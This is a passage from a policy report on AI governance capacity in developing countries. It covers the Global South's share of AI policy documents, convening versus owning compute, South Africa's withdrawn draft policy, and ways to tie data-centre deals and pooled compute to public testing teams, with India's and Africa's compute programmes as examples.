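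Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) uses a larger database of 734 policies, laws, strategies and voluntary commitments. It puts the Global South's share at 20% in 2017 and 38% in 2024. The second figure must cover only documents new in 2024, because Latin America, the Middle East, Africa, and all of Asia and the Pacific, including Japan and Australia, account for only 250 of the 734 documents, or 34%. The Global South's share of the full collection, including China, is probably below 30%. Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa together have only 8%, so the original finding holds for those two regions.

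Counting documents is a poor way to measure influence, because a government funding programme counts as much as the AI Act. Only 24 of the 734 documents are laws or binding agreements. Igarapé found that only the EU, China and Peru had comprehensive AI laws in force by January 2025. Peru is not a major AI power, but it had such a law when no rich country outside the EU did.

Adams and colleagues found some commitment to responsible AI in 126 of the 135 countries they studied, so most governments now have a framework. However, where a framework covered one of the study's topics, it was binding in 58% of cases in the Global North and only 22% in the South. They found evidence that the framework had been put into practice in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the South. In a foreword, Vilas Dhar, who heads an American foundation, argues that southern governments have the legal skill to write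 binding rules but lack bargaining power over technologies they depend on. Peru has passed a binding law despite such dependence, but it is less clear whether foreign developers will change anything to comply with it.

### Convening against owning

*Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), a University of Cambridge report, makes the fullest case that countries can gain influence by bringing others together. It analyses 327 official documents from 2015 to 2024 by ASEAN, the African Union, the G20 and APEC, a forum of Pacific economies. A language model sorted the texts by theme, and the researchers then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. All four groups gave priority to the same ten subjects, including education, work and climate policy, but preferred different tools.

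Turobov and colleagues conclude that governance power "lies in convening the conversation rather than monopolising the technology". Rival powers need somewhere to meet, and whoever provides the place has some control over the agenda, who attends and the first draft. ASEAN, for example, agreed with the United States to work on compatible AI rules, "noted" a Chinese initiative without endorsing it, and made a separate arrangement with India on skills. Having three partners makes it less dependent on any one of them.

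SAIIA's ownership view implies, by contrast, that such meetings will change texts but not what the owners of the machines do. The Cambridge evidence isn't enough to tell which prediction is right, because official documents show a forum's priorities but not whether the US government, the Chinese government or any company acted differently as a result.

Some of the supporting details are also weaker than they look. The report describes its "global majority" as representing 62% of world GDP, but that is APEC's share, and APEC includes both the United States and China. It presents seven Latin American countries as a group within APEC, but only Chile, Mexico and Peru are members. Its main example of agreement in the G20 is the 2019 AI principles, which took their wording from the OECD. In that case, convening power mainly helped spread a text that a group of mostly rich countries had already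 written.

Four of the five countries listed in the American chip rule of November 2026 belong to ASEAN, and they had no formal chance to comment before it took effect. This casts doubt on the claim by Turobov and colleagues that ASEAN's friendly relations with every major power force those powers "to engage on ASEAN's terms". Close business ties with China may even have helped put the four countries on the list.

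Convening has also changed what companies do, by more than one would expect from the ownership view. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, which South Korea hosted with Britain, 16 AI companies promised to publish plans for managing the most serious risks of their models, and many later did. The promise was voluntary, and a few companies already had such plans, but the summit gave the others a deadline and made their promise public.

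A poor country would find it difficult to gain influence by hosting summits. Britain, South Korea, France and India have hosted the main AI summits, and all four have sizeable technology industries and diplomatic services. A host also can't make other countries attend. The United States boycotted the 2025 G20 summit in South Africa, whose government had made developing countries' role in writing AI rules a theme of the meeting. The African Union complains that most meetings on AI governance take place in rich countries' cities, which are expensive to travel to.

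On the evidence so far, convening works best for setting the agenda and shaping texts. Ownership and control over supply matter more for enforcing a decision or cutting another country off. A region that relies on convening alone can get its concerns into a declaration, but it then depends on those with the chips to act on them.

### Why the Global South does not act as one

If developing countries always voted and bargained together, their numbers would give them much more influence. To explain why they don't, Cai and Guan classify countries by what they can do and what they want.

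For ability, they look at infrastructure, research, money, skilled people, and institutions, and rate each country low, medium or medium-high. They leave out a "high" rating because almost no southern country comes near the United States or China across the board. (They treat China as a provider of technology to the South.) To judge what a government wants, they read its strategies, draft laws, budgets and foreign partnerships. This gives four main types:

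- Development-first countries, such as Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda and most other African Union members, have limited means and want AI for farming, health and schools.
- Rule-balancing countries, such as Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore, use flexible regional guidelines to avoid choosing between American, European and Chinese rules.
- Sovereignty-shaping countries, such as India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, have large markets or a lot of capital and want to write rules of their own.
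- External-embedding countries, such as Pacific and Caribbean island states, have few specialists and mostly adopt templates from the EU, UNESCO or regional bodies.

If the UN proposed a shared pool of public compute with strict conditions on its use, Kenya would probably accept the conditions to get cheap access. Indonesia might object if the conditions followed one great power's rules too closely. India could prefer to build its own machines and offer its neighbours time on them. Fiji might need money for staff before it could use the pool. All four could support a declaration in favour of wider access but disagree on the important clauses.

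Data policy divides them as well. Turobov and colleagues find that the African Union and ASEAN tend to treat data as a national resource to be protected, while the G20 and APEC want it to cross borders freely. Indonesia and South Africa each belong to groups on both sides. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, the Fudan centre behind the typology, also lists different views of the UN and of sovereignty as obstacles within BRICS.

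People disagree even about whether to regulate. Chen quotes Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, telling the Shanghai conference that "governance is not about regulating at the very beginning". The campaigners in Geneva wanted the opposite for people in the same group of countries.

The typology is a useful sketch, but Cai and Guan assume from the start that ability limits what governments choose, so their four types can't prove that it does. They admit that Singapore and the Gulf states fit awkwardly and that South Africa, Brazil and Indonesia can change type from one subject to another. They also wrote for a conference where China was seeking southern partners, and they describe China's proposals more warmly than American or European ones.

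Their forecast is still plausible. They expect southern countries to form loose coalitions on particular subjects, such as affordable compute, open models and data in local languages, but no united bloc soon. They also observe that these countries have the most say in non-binding forums and the least in technical bodies and export-control arrangements. A coalition of six countries that sends engineers to a standards committee might therefore have more influence than a hundred countries that sign a declaration.

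### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa has more AI infrastructure than most of its neighbours. It was the only African country with AI chips in either cloud census. According to SAIIA, it also has a state-owned high-performance computing centre that it already shares with the region. South Africa chaired the G20 in 2025 and used the position to argue that developing countries should help write AI rules.

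Despite this, the communications minister withdrew the draft national AI policy in April 2026 because it contained invented references. The Cabinet had approved the draft only weeks earlier without catching them.

Even a more capable model might only have produced more convincing references. The missing step was for someone to look up each of the 67 sources. At five minutes each, that would have taken

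67 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 5.6 hours

or less than one working day. A short-staffed department may have felt that it could not spare the day, in which case it needed people and a rule that somebody signs off the references.

The invented references did much greater damage by causing two of the draft's proposals to fail, a national AI commission and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI. SAIIA considers much of the draft's substance sound. The commission could have given South Africa a public body to supervise AI, and the fund would have been an unusual idea to propose to other governments. Any delegate who disliked either idea could now point to the invented sources and avoid discussing it.

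## Ways to make infrastructure spending build governance capacity

If a government department can't spare a day to check 67 references, a new data centre nearby won't free up that time. The operator hires electricians, network engineers and guards to run the site. It also pays some tax, but the finance ministry decides separately whether to spend any of it on AI inspectors. None of this trains a tester or gives anyone the legal power to inspect. The Irish Examiner's *Rapid spread of AI may worsen global inequality, UN warns* quotes the UN scientific panel's warning that countries relying on foreign systems may "gain access to AI while losing practical control over its standards".

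A government that wants both new infrastructure and the capacity to supervise it has to make each stage of construction depend on building that capacity. If a company wanted to build a second data centre in Marenia, for example, parliament could pass an inspection law before the ministry issues the building permit. The grid operator could wait to connect the site until the regulator has hired six testers, whose salaries the company would pay. The company could then owe computing time and an annual fee for as long as the site runs.

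Governments have five main ways to make infrastructure spending build governance capacity. They differ in who has to agree, and each can still leave a country with computing hardware but no regulators.

### Terms in investment agreements

A host government can ask for the most before construction, while the company still needs land, power and permits. *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development* (Effoduh, Eze and Ufot, 2024) suggests that governments could require operators to reserve part of their capacity for education or public bodies at a discount, and perhaps take a stake in the business. A government could also ask for audit rights and staff training.

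These terms need precise wording, since a company can satisfy a promise to "support local AI skills" with one workshop. A stronger clause would require the company to pay six inspectors for five years, let the regulator choose them, and give them access to the records of large customers within five working days of a request. It should also bind the company's tenants, because a host that signs only with a cloud company may have no right to question the AI developers who rent from that company.

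The company, the investment ministry and usually the company's lenders have to agree to the terms. The AI regulator, if one exists, often has no part in the negotiations, and the investment ministry may trade away audit rights for a bigger project. The company can also play neighbouring countries off against each other. Governments in the region could prevent this by agreeing on minimum terms, but the one with the cheapest electricity would be tempted to abandon the agreement.

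Training clauses fail because the company that trains the inspectors can hire them away. Paying for permanent posts at competitive salaries helps more than paying for courses.

### Pooled regional compute

Several countries can buy and run one set of machines together. The EU's EuroHPC programme does this with money from the EU, its member states and companies, under access rules that the members negotiate. Each country pays less than it would alone, and small states get a say over a large machine. In a brief on compute, T20 Brasil recommends regional sharing because most countries can't sensibly afford large investments of their own.

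Pooling compute builds governance capacity only if the members pay for more than machines. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) includes a proposal for a shared hub anchored by India's public supercomputers. The hub would give partner countries compute credits, but it would also host multilingual models and train government teams. A Kenyan regulator's staff, for example, could then learn to test a model on the machines they would later use.

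The members of a shared computing hub have to agree on its site, each country's share of the cost and who gets priority for computing time. The priority rules can easily keep the hub from building governance capacity. If it allots time by scientific merit or ability to pay, university researchers and start-ups will fill it, and a regulator investigating an urgent complaint will have to wait. Reserving a share of the time for public testers would solve this, as long as they can use it at short notice.

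Akimitsu points out that building at scale lowers unit costs but can concentrate operational and cyber risk, and that long-lived investments leave fewer options when technology or politics changes. The country that hosts the hub also gains power over the other countries, since its courts and police can get access to the machines.

Another difficulty is which countries get to join. According to the University of Oxford, researchers have proposed to the British Parliament that Britain join Canada, France, Japan and South Korea in an international consortium to build advanced AI. Such a group might strengthen the position of rich countries outside the United States and China without improving that of poorer ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) instead suggests that developing countries pool their own finance for shared infrastructure, which would give them control over the rules but a much smaller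 budget.

### Programmable sovereignty and imported chips

The most ambitious argument for pooling is that a small reserve of compute makes a government's rules credible. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026), published by the Portulans Institute, a research organisation in Washington, observes that only the United States and China come close to controlling every layer of AI production. Other states can write rules, but the owner of a model can withdraw it. The paper therefore defines "programmable sovereignty" as governance backed by a deliberately minimal amount of hardware, above all pooled compute, so that a country can withstand a cut-off and negotiate to regain access.

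They compare the reserve to a spare wheel. A driver who carries one still buys tyres from the usual supplier, but a puncture doesn't leave the car stranded.

Pooled compute is one of seven mechanisms in their scheme. The other six are:

- rules built directly into AI systems and public purchasing
- control over which models may process which data
- independent evaluation
- agreements on moving data across borders
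- tracking of reliability problems
- the use of a large combined market as leverage

García-Herrero and Dutta rate seven major economies on these levers and on eleven layers of AI production. The EU leads on five of the seven levers but is weak in nine of the eleven layers. Taiwan leads in chip manufacturing but gets the lowest rating on every lever. They conclude that states with complementary strengths should form a coalition, as European countries did when they divided up the building of Airbus aircraft. They want the members to agree on the rules before building anything, because a state that supplies compute on terms set by another member alone would only replace one dependence with another.

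The claim about credibility makes sense for bans on unsafe models. A government's threat to ban a model is more believable if its hospitals can manage without that model, and a reserve makes refusing it easier. A reserve does much less to help a country shape a technical text, for which testers matter more.

García-Herrero and Dutta's main evidence is the June 2026 suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which only partly supports their argument. Neither pooled compute nor a national data centre would have restored either model to Europe. Pooled compute would have helped only ministries that had already adapted and tested an open-weight model to run on it. A backup therefore requires a working replacement model and staff to maintain it, as well as the machines.

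The reserve would also run on imported chips. This matters less at first than one might expect, since installed chips keep working after a supplier stops selling. Suppose each accelerator lasts five years and the coalition replaces a fifth of them every year. If supplies stopped, then

- after one year, 80% of the machines would still be in use
- after two years, 60%
- after five years, none

The decline could be faster if repairs or software updates also stopped. Even so, a coalition would have a year or two to negotiate, whereas users of Fable 5 had one evening. García-Herrero and Dutta accept that members would still import advanced chips, and claim only that dependence would become reversible. On these numbers, that claim is fair for a short dispute but not for a long one, in which the supplier can wait.

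They are too optimistic in arguing that, with Taiwan and South Korea as members, neither Washington nor Beijing could easily deny the coalition chips. American export controls have already restricted Huawei's access to Taiwan's TSMC, so Washington could still restrict the coalition's supply even with Taiwan as a member.

The paper acknowledges that a member that has built enough capacity of its own may stop sharing it, and leaves how to prevent this to later work. It also acknowledges that Airbus is a successful case rather than a typical one. Its ratings cover no African or Latin American country, so a poorer region would have to work out for itself what it could offer such a coalition.

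### Joint purchasing and cloud credits

Countries that don't want to own machines can bargain for computing time together. *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (Digital Watch, 2025) records a 2025 panel where Fabro Steibel of Brazil's Institute for Technology and Society proposed a "Gavi for AI". Gavi is an alliance that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000 and, according to Steibel, now buys more than a third of the world's vaccines each year. His version would have three working groups: one to raise and account for the money, one to decide what to buy, and one to decide how to share it out.

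A buyer of a third of all vaccines can move prices, but a buyer of compute would be in a much weaker position. If the proposed $3 billion UN fund for AI spent everything on data centres in one year, its spending would be less than 1% of what five technology companies invested in 2025. Ivy Lau-Schindewolf of OpenAI told the same panel that the problem is more than unequal access because "everyone needs more". Her company is one of the largest buyers competing for the same chips, but she is right that sellers have little reason to offer discounts during a shortage.

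Joint buyers may gain more from better contract terms than from lower prices. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI* (Bioni, Pigatto et al., 2026), a paper for the G7, proposes common purchasing rules that would require AI systems to be open to audit and able to exchange data with competing products. It also proposes enforceable guarantees of access, with clauses on continuity of service. If twenty ministries refuse to buy a system whose logs they can't read, the supplier has a good reason to open the logs. The paper adds that developing economies must be able to meet the same standards, since otherwise the rules would favour suppliers and countries that are already ahead.

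The buyers need to agree on a common contract, which is difficult for governments with different purchasing laws and preferred suppliers. A continuity clause may get them compensation, but it won't keep the service running if the supplier's home government orders it to stop.

Cloud credits are simpler because a company can grant them on its own, but this also means it can let them expire or limit them to its own platform. Donated credits can also look more generous than they are. If a company values a gift at $1 million using its list price, but large customers pay half that price, a large customer could buy the same computing time for $500,000. A brief for the G20's think-tank network, carried by the West African think tank WATHI, suggests that the G20 set common methods for valuing donated compute, data and expert time.

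Governments can issue credits too. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, reports that some Chinese cities offer vouchers that cover 40–50% of computing costs. A public testing team would need vouchers for the full amount because, unlike a start-up that expects revenue, it earns nothing from its work.

### Finance from development banks and funds

A lender can fund a regulator in the same project as the machines. It might release the second part of a loan only after an evaluation centre has opened and published its first tests. The finance ministry, the lender's board and often its donor governments have to agree to these terms. Machines are easier to finance than a testing team because the lender can verify delivery. The team needs salaries every year and earns no revenue to repay a loan, so it needs grants or a protected line in the national budget.

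Velasco, Adan and colleagues (2026), in *Financing the AI Triad*, looked for lessons in nine international funds, mostly for health and climate. They propose four steps for each country:

1. Its government writes an investment case for data, algorithms and compute, with budgets and indicators.
2. A board with balanced membership and independent experts reviews it, including for the risk that narrow interests will capture the project.
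3. The fund pays for the first stage, usually 12 months, and the country records where it started.
4. Reviewers check progress regularly, and the fund releases more money according to the results.

They also recommend that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes, that donors replenish the fund every three to five years, and that the fund keep a year of payments in reserve. The reserve matters particularly for testers, who would leave if an election in a donor country delayed their salaries.

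This design is sensible, but the evidence behind it is thin. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that no published research has established which methods of financing AI are effective in poorer countries. They also leave a large gap in what the fund would pay for, because they call skilled people and governance essential but build the financing plan around data, algorithms and compute. A country could follow the plan fully and still have nobody to inspect the result, unless it added a regulator to the investment case.

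*AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report financed by the Asian Development Bank, comes much closer to a direct link. A digital public good is open software, data or content that meets a set standard and serves development goals. No AI system has yet been recognized as one, so the researchers interviewed 21 experts and surveyed 37 people to find out what recognition would take.

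They conclude that an open licence isn't enough if the users lack the compute, data and skills to run a system or check it. Of their ten recommendations, three bear directly on the link:

- Development banks and donors should help pay for public compute, with priority for uses in the public interest and safeguards against dependence on one supplier.
- Funders should renew their support on the basis of regular reports about who used a system, what it cost and what harm it did.
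- Governments should have local centres that can test and audit AI before they adopt these systems, and should train the officials who buy them.

The third is the most useful of the three because it requires a ministry to have testers before it can adopt a system, which gives the ministry a reason to hire them. The study used a small, hand-picked group of experts, so it shows that informed people find this reasonable, but not that it works. The rule, if applied strictly, could also keep a good malaria model out of clinics for years while the government set up its centre. A regional centre could do the first tests in the meantime.

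### Model access for public testers

The fifth instrument is an agreement by a developer to let public testers examine its models, including ones that aren't yet on sale. It supplies no hardware to the country. A useful agreement would say which models it covers, how much time testers get before release, what they may publish, and how much notice the developer must give before ending their access. Since June 2026, it would probably also need US government support.

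*Voice and Access in AI*, the 2024 Oxford white paper by Adan and colleagues, explains why the states that host the leading developers hold back. The same model can serve peaceful and harmful purposes, so those states restrict it. The white paper proposes three responses:

- Interest alignment looks for arrangements that benefit both sides. Thai testers who find a flaw in a model's safeguards, for example, protect its American users as well.
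- Participatory architecture gives the excluded countries a place in the institutions that make decisions.
- Safety assurance gives the leading states evidence that wider access won't spread dangerous abilities.

For the near term, Adan and colleagues recommend better internet connections, national data infrastructure, AI education and stronger regional bodies. They put no immediate emphasis on building large data centres, even though their paper focuses heavily on access to compute. A regional body may matter most for getting access to models, because a developer that wouldn't negotiate with 15 small testing institutes might negotiate with one body that represents them all.

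A country can also use infrastructure to get access to frontier models. If a developer wants to rent half of a new Marenian data centre, Marenia can make early testing of the developer's models a condition of the lease. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes two UN-level frameworks that could support such deals, one for evaluating frontier models and one for access to infrastructure. These are separate annexes of a single roadmap, but governments could link them by giving every country in the access scheme a role in designing the evaluations.

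Access agreements fail when the developer controls too much, for example when it can veto publication, show testers only a finished model, or stop renewing the agreement after a bad result. Owning machines helps a region little unless the developer is willing to put a copy of its model on them.

### What a 5% reserve would buy

Suppose Marenia's new data centre has 1,000 accelerators, which would fill about 14 standard Nvidia racks and draw roughly 1.4 megawatts before cooling. The agreement reserves 5% of them for public testing all year. Marenia employs 12 testers at $60,000 each, including overheads, and they work 44 weeks a year. Suppose also that renting an accelerator costs $3 an hour, though prices vary with the chip, the contract and the country.

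A typical evaluation here uses two eight-chip servers for a week, which together can run a trillion-parameter open-weight model at 8 bits. It takes 28 person-weeks of work, about as much as METR's autumn study of Anthropic or grading every answer in a full ten-language test.

| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved time per year | 1,000 × 5% × 8,760 hours | 438,000 accelerator-hours |
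| Value of that time | 438,000 × $3 | $1,314,000 |
| Staff | 12 × $60,000 | $720,000 |
| Compute for one evaluation | 16 × 168 hours | 2,688 accelerator-hours |
| Evaluations the compute allows | 438,000 ÷ 2,688 | about 163 |
| Evaluations the staff allow | 12 × 44 ÷ 28 | about 19 |

The 12 testers could therefore use only about 12% of the reserve. The rental price wouldn't change that, because there are too few testers.

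Marenia might do better to ask for part of the reserve in cash. Each evaluation would cost about $8,000 in computing time and $38,000 in salaries, so if Marenia could divide the whole $2,034,000 as it liked, it could pay about 28 testers to carry out about 44 evaluations. If computing time were priced at $2 an hour, the total would be about 37 evaluations, and at $4 about 51. Across that range of prices, Marenia would carry out roughly two to three times as many tests, using far less computing time than the full reserve provides.

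The company may not agree to this exchange, because lending machines that would otherwise be idle at night costs it much less than paying cash. Marenia would also have to find 28 people who can do the work, which could take years. And some tests need far more computing time than this one, especially those in which the team retrains a model to see how easily its safeguards can be removed. A reasonable compromise would be to reserve 2% of the machines and take the other 3% as an annual payment for salaries. At $3 an hour, that payment would be about $788,000, enough for 13 more testers.

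Marenia could not use these hours to test a closed model unless its developer cooperated. The reserve is most valuable for testing the open-weight models that local hospitals and ministries run.

### Objections to the link

In the example, 88% of the reserve would go unused, which gives some support to worries about idle hardware. Richardson and colleagues also found that a lack of customers was one of the problems in data centre projects abroad. Governments can reduce the risk by starting with rented machines and reserving more as the team grows. The agreement could also let the operator sell any hours that the testers haven't booked a month ahead and pay part of the income to the regulator. Planning for skills and machines together, as the Ada Lovelace Institute recommends, would prevent much of the waste.

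Capture by suppliers is harder to deal with. A tester whose salary, training and computing time all come from one company may hesitate to embarrass it, even if the company never threatens anyone. Marenia can reduce this dependence by collecting the money as a fee paid into a public fund, letting the regulator appoint its own staff, and using software that also runs on other companies' machines. It should also rent some capacity elsewhere for testing the host company's own products. The regulator would still be somewhat dependent on the company, but it would be even less independent with no money at all.

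Lenders attach their own conditions. A development bank might insist on a particular supplier or on data rules that suit its largest shareholder. Velasco and colleagues' proposed 20% limit on each donor's votes would stop one government from dictating terms, but three allied donors could still hold 60%. Recipient countries would be safer if decisions needed separate majorities of donors and recipients. Conditions can also be useful. Requiring the government to publish its test results, for example, might protect testers from their own minister.

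The most serious objection is that poor countries need the money for other things. T20 Brasil's brief on compute says that large public investments in it take money from health care and education, and that countries that make them may still fail or earn too little. This objection is strong against frontier-scale data centres but much weaker against a testing team. Marenia's 12 testers cost $720,000 a year, and if they stop a faulty system from turning away children with malaria, the health ministry also benefits. A government should have to show such benefits in its investment case, and a country without enough nurses may reasonably rely on a regional team instead.

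Wider access could also spread dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* distinguishes sharing the resources to develop AI, which raises more concern about the spread of powerful technology, from sharing access to finished systems, which may be easier to arrange but needs protection against malicious use. T20 Brasil argues that concentrated supply makes beneficial uses more expensive without preventing harmful ones. The claim about harmful uses is too strong, because a supplier that can refuse customers will stop some misuse, even if it misses plenty.

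The reserve is too small for anyone to secretly train a frontier model on it. Its fifty H100s, running at full speed, would need about 320 years to perform the operations used to train Grok 4. But someone could use them to strip the safeguards from an existing open-weight model, so Marenia should check who uses the reserve, keep records of what they run and require a second person to approve risky tests. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2025) similarly combines technology transfer and training with measures to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading.

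### Measures of success

The number of accelerators installed or people trained is weak evidence of whether a country can govern AI better. Effoduh and colleagues propose four broader tests of a fair arrangement: who receives the benefits, who bears the costs, whether the country has a voice in technical standards, and whether its own capacity grows. García-Herrero and Dutta suggest tracking the share of critical AI uses that have had no independent evaluation or have no replacement if the supplier withdraws. A government could turn these ideas into a short list of measures and record the figures before it signs any agreement.

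| What to measure each year | What would suggest failure |
|---|---|
| Evaluations completed and published | The hours go unused, or results stay secret |
| Share of important public AI systems that local staff have tested | The share stays flat while spending on machines rises |
| Days between an inspector's request and the operator's records | Requests go unanswered or end up in court |
| Testers still in public service three years after training | Most have left for the supplier or gone abroad |
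| Critical services that have practised switching to another model | The replacement exists only on paper |
| Changes by developers or negotiators that cite the country's findings | Other governments receive the reports but nothing changes |

The last row is the only one that measures voice, and it is the hardest to interpret. A developer may fix a flaw without saying who found it, or cite a report to justify something it had already planned. Testers can make their influence easier to judge by dating their findings, sending them to the developer before publication and repeating the same test after the next update. If failures in Kiswahili drop soon after the developer receives the report, but failures in a language the report didn't cover do not, the report probably contributed to the improvement.

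A rise in these figures could still come from better schools or a new minister. A development bank that finances several countries could check for this by introducing the governance terms in some countries before others and comparing the two groups. The comparison would be most useful if all the countries had similar machines, because any difference in testing would then be less likely to come from the hardware.

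## What regional programmes have done so far

Until a development bank runs a comparison like that, the best evidence comes from programmes already under way in India, Africa, Southeast Asia and Europe. They started at different times and for different reasons, so they make a poor experiment, but the same five questions apply to each:

- How much money did its sponsors promise, and how much have they spent?
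- How many accelerators are running?
- Who may use them, and at what price?
- Who owns and operates them?
- Which governance body, testing team or rule came with them?

Dates matter for all five, because sponsors often publicise machines a year or more before anyone can use them.

### India's shared accelerators

In March 2024 India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of Rs 10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time; a crore is ten million). The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it. According to MeitY's *Steps to Develop Sovereign AI Capabilities* (2025), a written reply to parliament, compute gets Rs 4,563 crore, or 44% of the budget, while "Safe & Trusted AI" gets Rs 20.46 crore, or 0.2%. Overheads and contingencies get five times as much as safety.

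The ministry has spent much less than it promised. ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) cites a parliamentary committee's figures of Rs 19.24 crore in the first financial year and Rs 256.86 crore in the next nine months. By December 2025 the mission had therefore spent

(19.24 + 256.86) ÷ 10,372 ≈ 2.7%

of its budget, more than a third of the way through the five years. Officials told the committee that they had needed time to set up the institution, consult and write guidelines. For 2026–27 the ministry asked for Rs 2,000 crore and got half of it.

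Official GPU totals mostly count chips that companies have agreed to supply. MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025), published on 30 May 2025, gives a total of more than 34,000, but about 17,300 had been installed by mid-June, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. The official total had reached 38,231 by March 2026, according to *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026).

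The number in use may be far smaller. The blog veda.ng, citing an *Economic Times* report on a letter to the companies, says the companies had committed 33,099 GPUs, the scheme had assigned 12,638 to projects, and users were running 7,418, or 22% of those committed. These figures are second-hand and undated, but they fit what a senior official said in Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026): "There is not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now."

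Another official figure is harder to interpret. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects. But the start-up Sarvam AI reportedly got 4,096 H100s for six months, which comes to

4,096 × 24 × 182 ≈ 17.9 million GPU-hours

for one company. The official total presumably leaves out the largest model-building projects, so it can't show how busy the machines are.

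Start-ups, small firms, universities, students and government agencies can apply for time through an online portal. MeitY's *Democratization of AI Infrastructure* (2025) gives an average price of Rs 115 per GPU-hour, of which the government pays up to 40%. A user would then pay

115 × 0.6 = Rs 69

which is close to the Rs 65 that ministers advertise. Better chips cost more. An H100 costs Rs 153 an hour on demand, according to veda.ng, or about Rs 92 after the subsidy. That is roughly a dollar, a third of the rental price assumed for Marenia's data centre, so price alone probably doesn't explain the low uptake.

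Private companies own and operate the machines. Fourteen have won bids, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta, and they buy mostly American chips. The government now intends to let them sell computing time worldwide at commercial prices until Indian demand grows. They will have to vet those customers, because renting much capacity to Chinese AI companies would make them subject to the American data-centre control of November 2026.

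In the next bidding round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will itself buy five years of computing time and allocate it as people apply. Taxpayers, rather than the companies, will then bear the cost of idle machines. The ministry has also ordered its own system for a government data centre in Delhi. The system is rated at 1.1 exaflops, which would equal about 1,100 H100s if the rating refers to 16-bit arithmetic.

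### Who gets India's computing time

Olga Ustyuzhantseva, writing for the Global Center on AI Governance, argues that a government makes some of its most important decisions about AI when it organises access to compute, before it regulates anything. India's compute portal is open to many groups, but on terms the government set in advance. Applicants generally need to belong to an institution, present a viable project and work within the portal's technical rules. A research institute or a start-up with investors can meet these requirements more easily than a small group in a provincial town. Ustyuzhantseva accepts that large systems need rules, but she objects to treating this kind of access as equal.

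The figures partly support her. In March 2026, 78 of the 190 approved projects were with government bodies, 46 with start-ups and small firms, and 27 with researchers, according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission*. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) reports that over 85% of a compute subsidy of more than Rs 1,100 crore went to home-grown generative models. The government had probably only allocated this subsidy, which the think tank describes as disbursed, because the amount is about four times what the mission had spent by December 2025. IndiaAI's official web page *Number of Our Users* lists Rs 1,326 crore as allocated.

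Spending most of the subsidy on building models is defensible, because training uses far more compute than other work. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and other companies have produced speech and video models. But under the subsidy's terms, a campaign group that wanted to audit a ministry's chatbot would have to ask the government itself for GPUs and persuade it that the audit was a viable project. With so many GPUs idle, the mission could give such groups access at almost no cost.

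### India's safety institute

In early 2025 India's IT ministry (MeitY) announced its first 18,000 GPUs and a national AI Safety Institute in the same statement, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). The institute works through universities and research groups and has no regulatory powers.

The mission also funds eight research projects under its safety heading. One, ParakhAI, is an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms together with the people they affect. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body that writes technical standards, is a partner in three others, including one on testing large language models. This is sensible because a body that helps develop a test can later write it into a standard. The ministry chose all eight projects by December 2024, before the shared GPUs were available, so this work did not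 have to wait for compute.

A shortage of machines doesn't limit Indian testing now either. If the *Economic Times* breakdown is right, nobody was using 25,681 of the committed GPUs. The typical evaluation in the Marenian example needed 2,688 accelerator-hours, which the unused GPUs could supply in

2,688 ÷ 25,681 ≈ 0.1 hours

or about six minutes. Yet India was not among the nine participants in the joint test of AI models, even though one of the ten languages was Telugu, which more than 80 million Indians speak. The institute was only months old at the time, which may explain its absence.

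India's rules for online platforms have a similar weakness. In February 2026 the government required platforms to label AI-generated media and required large platforms to use automated tools to catch unlawful material, according to Tech Policy Press. That July the BBC reported that Instagram had allegedly run paid advertisements directing Indian users to child sexual abuse material, which suggests the advertisements had passed an automated review. Within a day the government ordered Meta to disable the content and gave it a week to explain. India could issue that order because of its law and its huge market. But to check in advance whether such a filter works, India would also need good test cases and access to Meta's system, which the shared GPUs don't provide.

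### Africa's facilities and partnerships

Africa has about 1% of the world's data centre capacity, according to SAIIA. In 2024, the African Union adopted a continental AI strategy that emphasises home-grown solutions but relies on companies, national governments and donors to supply the machines.

Cassava Technologies, which runs data centres and fibre networks across Africa, has the best-known AI facility. In 2025 it announced plans for about 3,000 Nvidia GPUs in South Africa, with more to follow in Egypt, Kenya, Morocco and Nigeria. SAIIA points out that Nvidia is Cassava's supplier, its partner in selling cloud services and one of its shareholders. As a shareholder, Nvidia has reason to keep supplying Cassava with chips and to discourage it from buying from competitors.

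Cassava has no American parent company to receive a US warrant, which for a host government is still one advantage over an American cloud region. But customers pay commercial prices, and a government that wanted time on the machines for public testers would have to negotiate for it.

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, Shikoh Gitau, founder of the Kenyan technology company Qhala, put a number on Africa's needs. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) records her estimate that Africa needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has about 5% of that. Running all year round, this work would occupy

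2,500,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 285 GPUs

or about four standard Nvidia racks. The 5% comes to only 14 GPUs.

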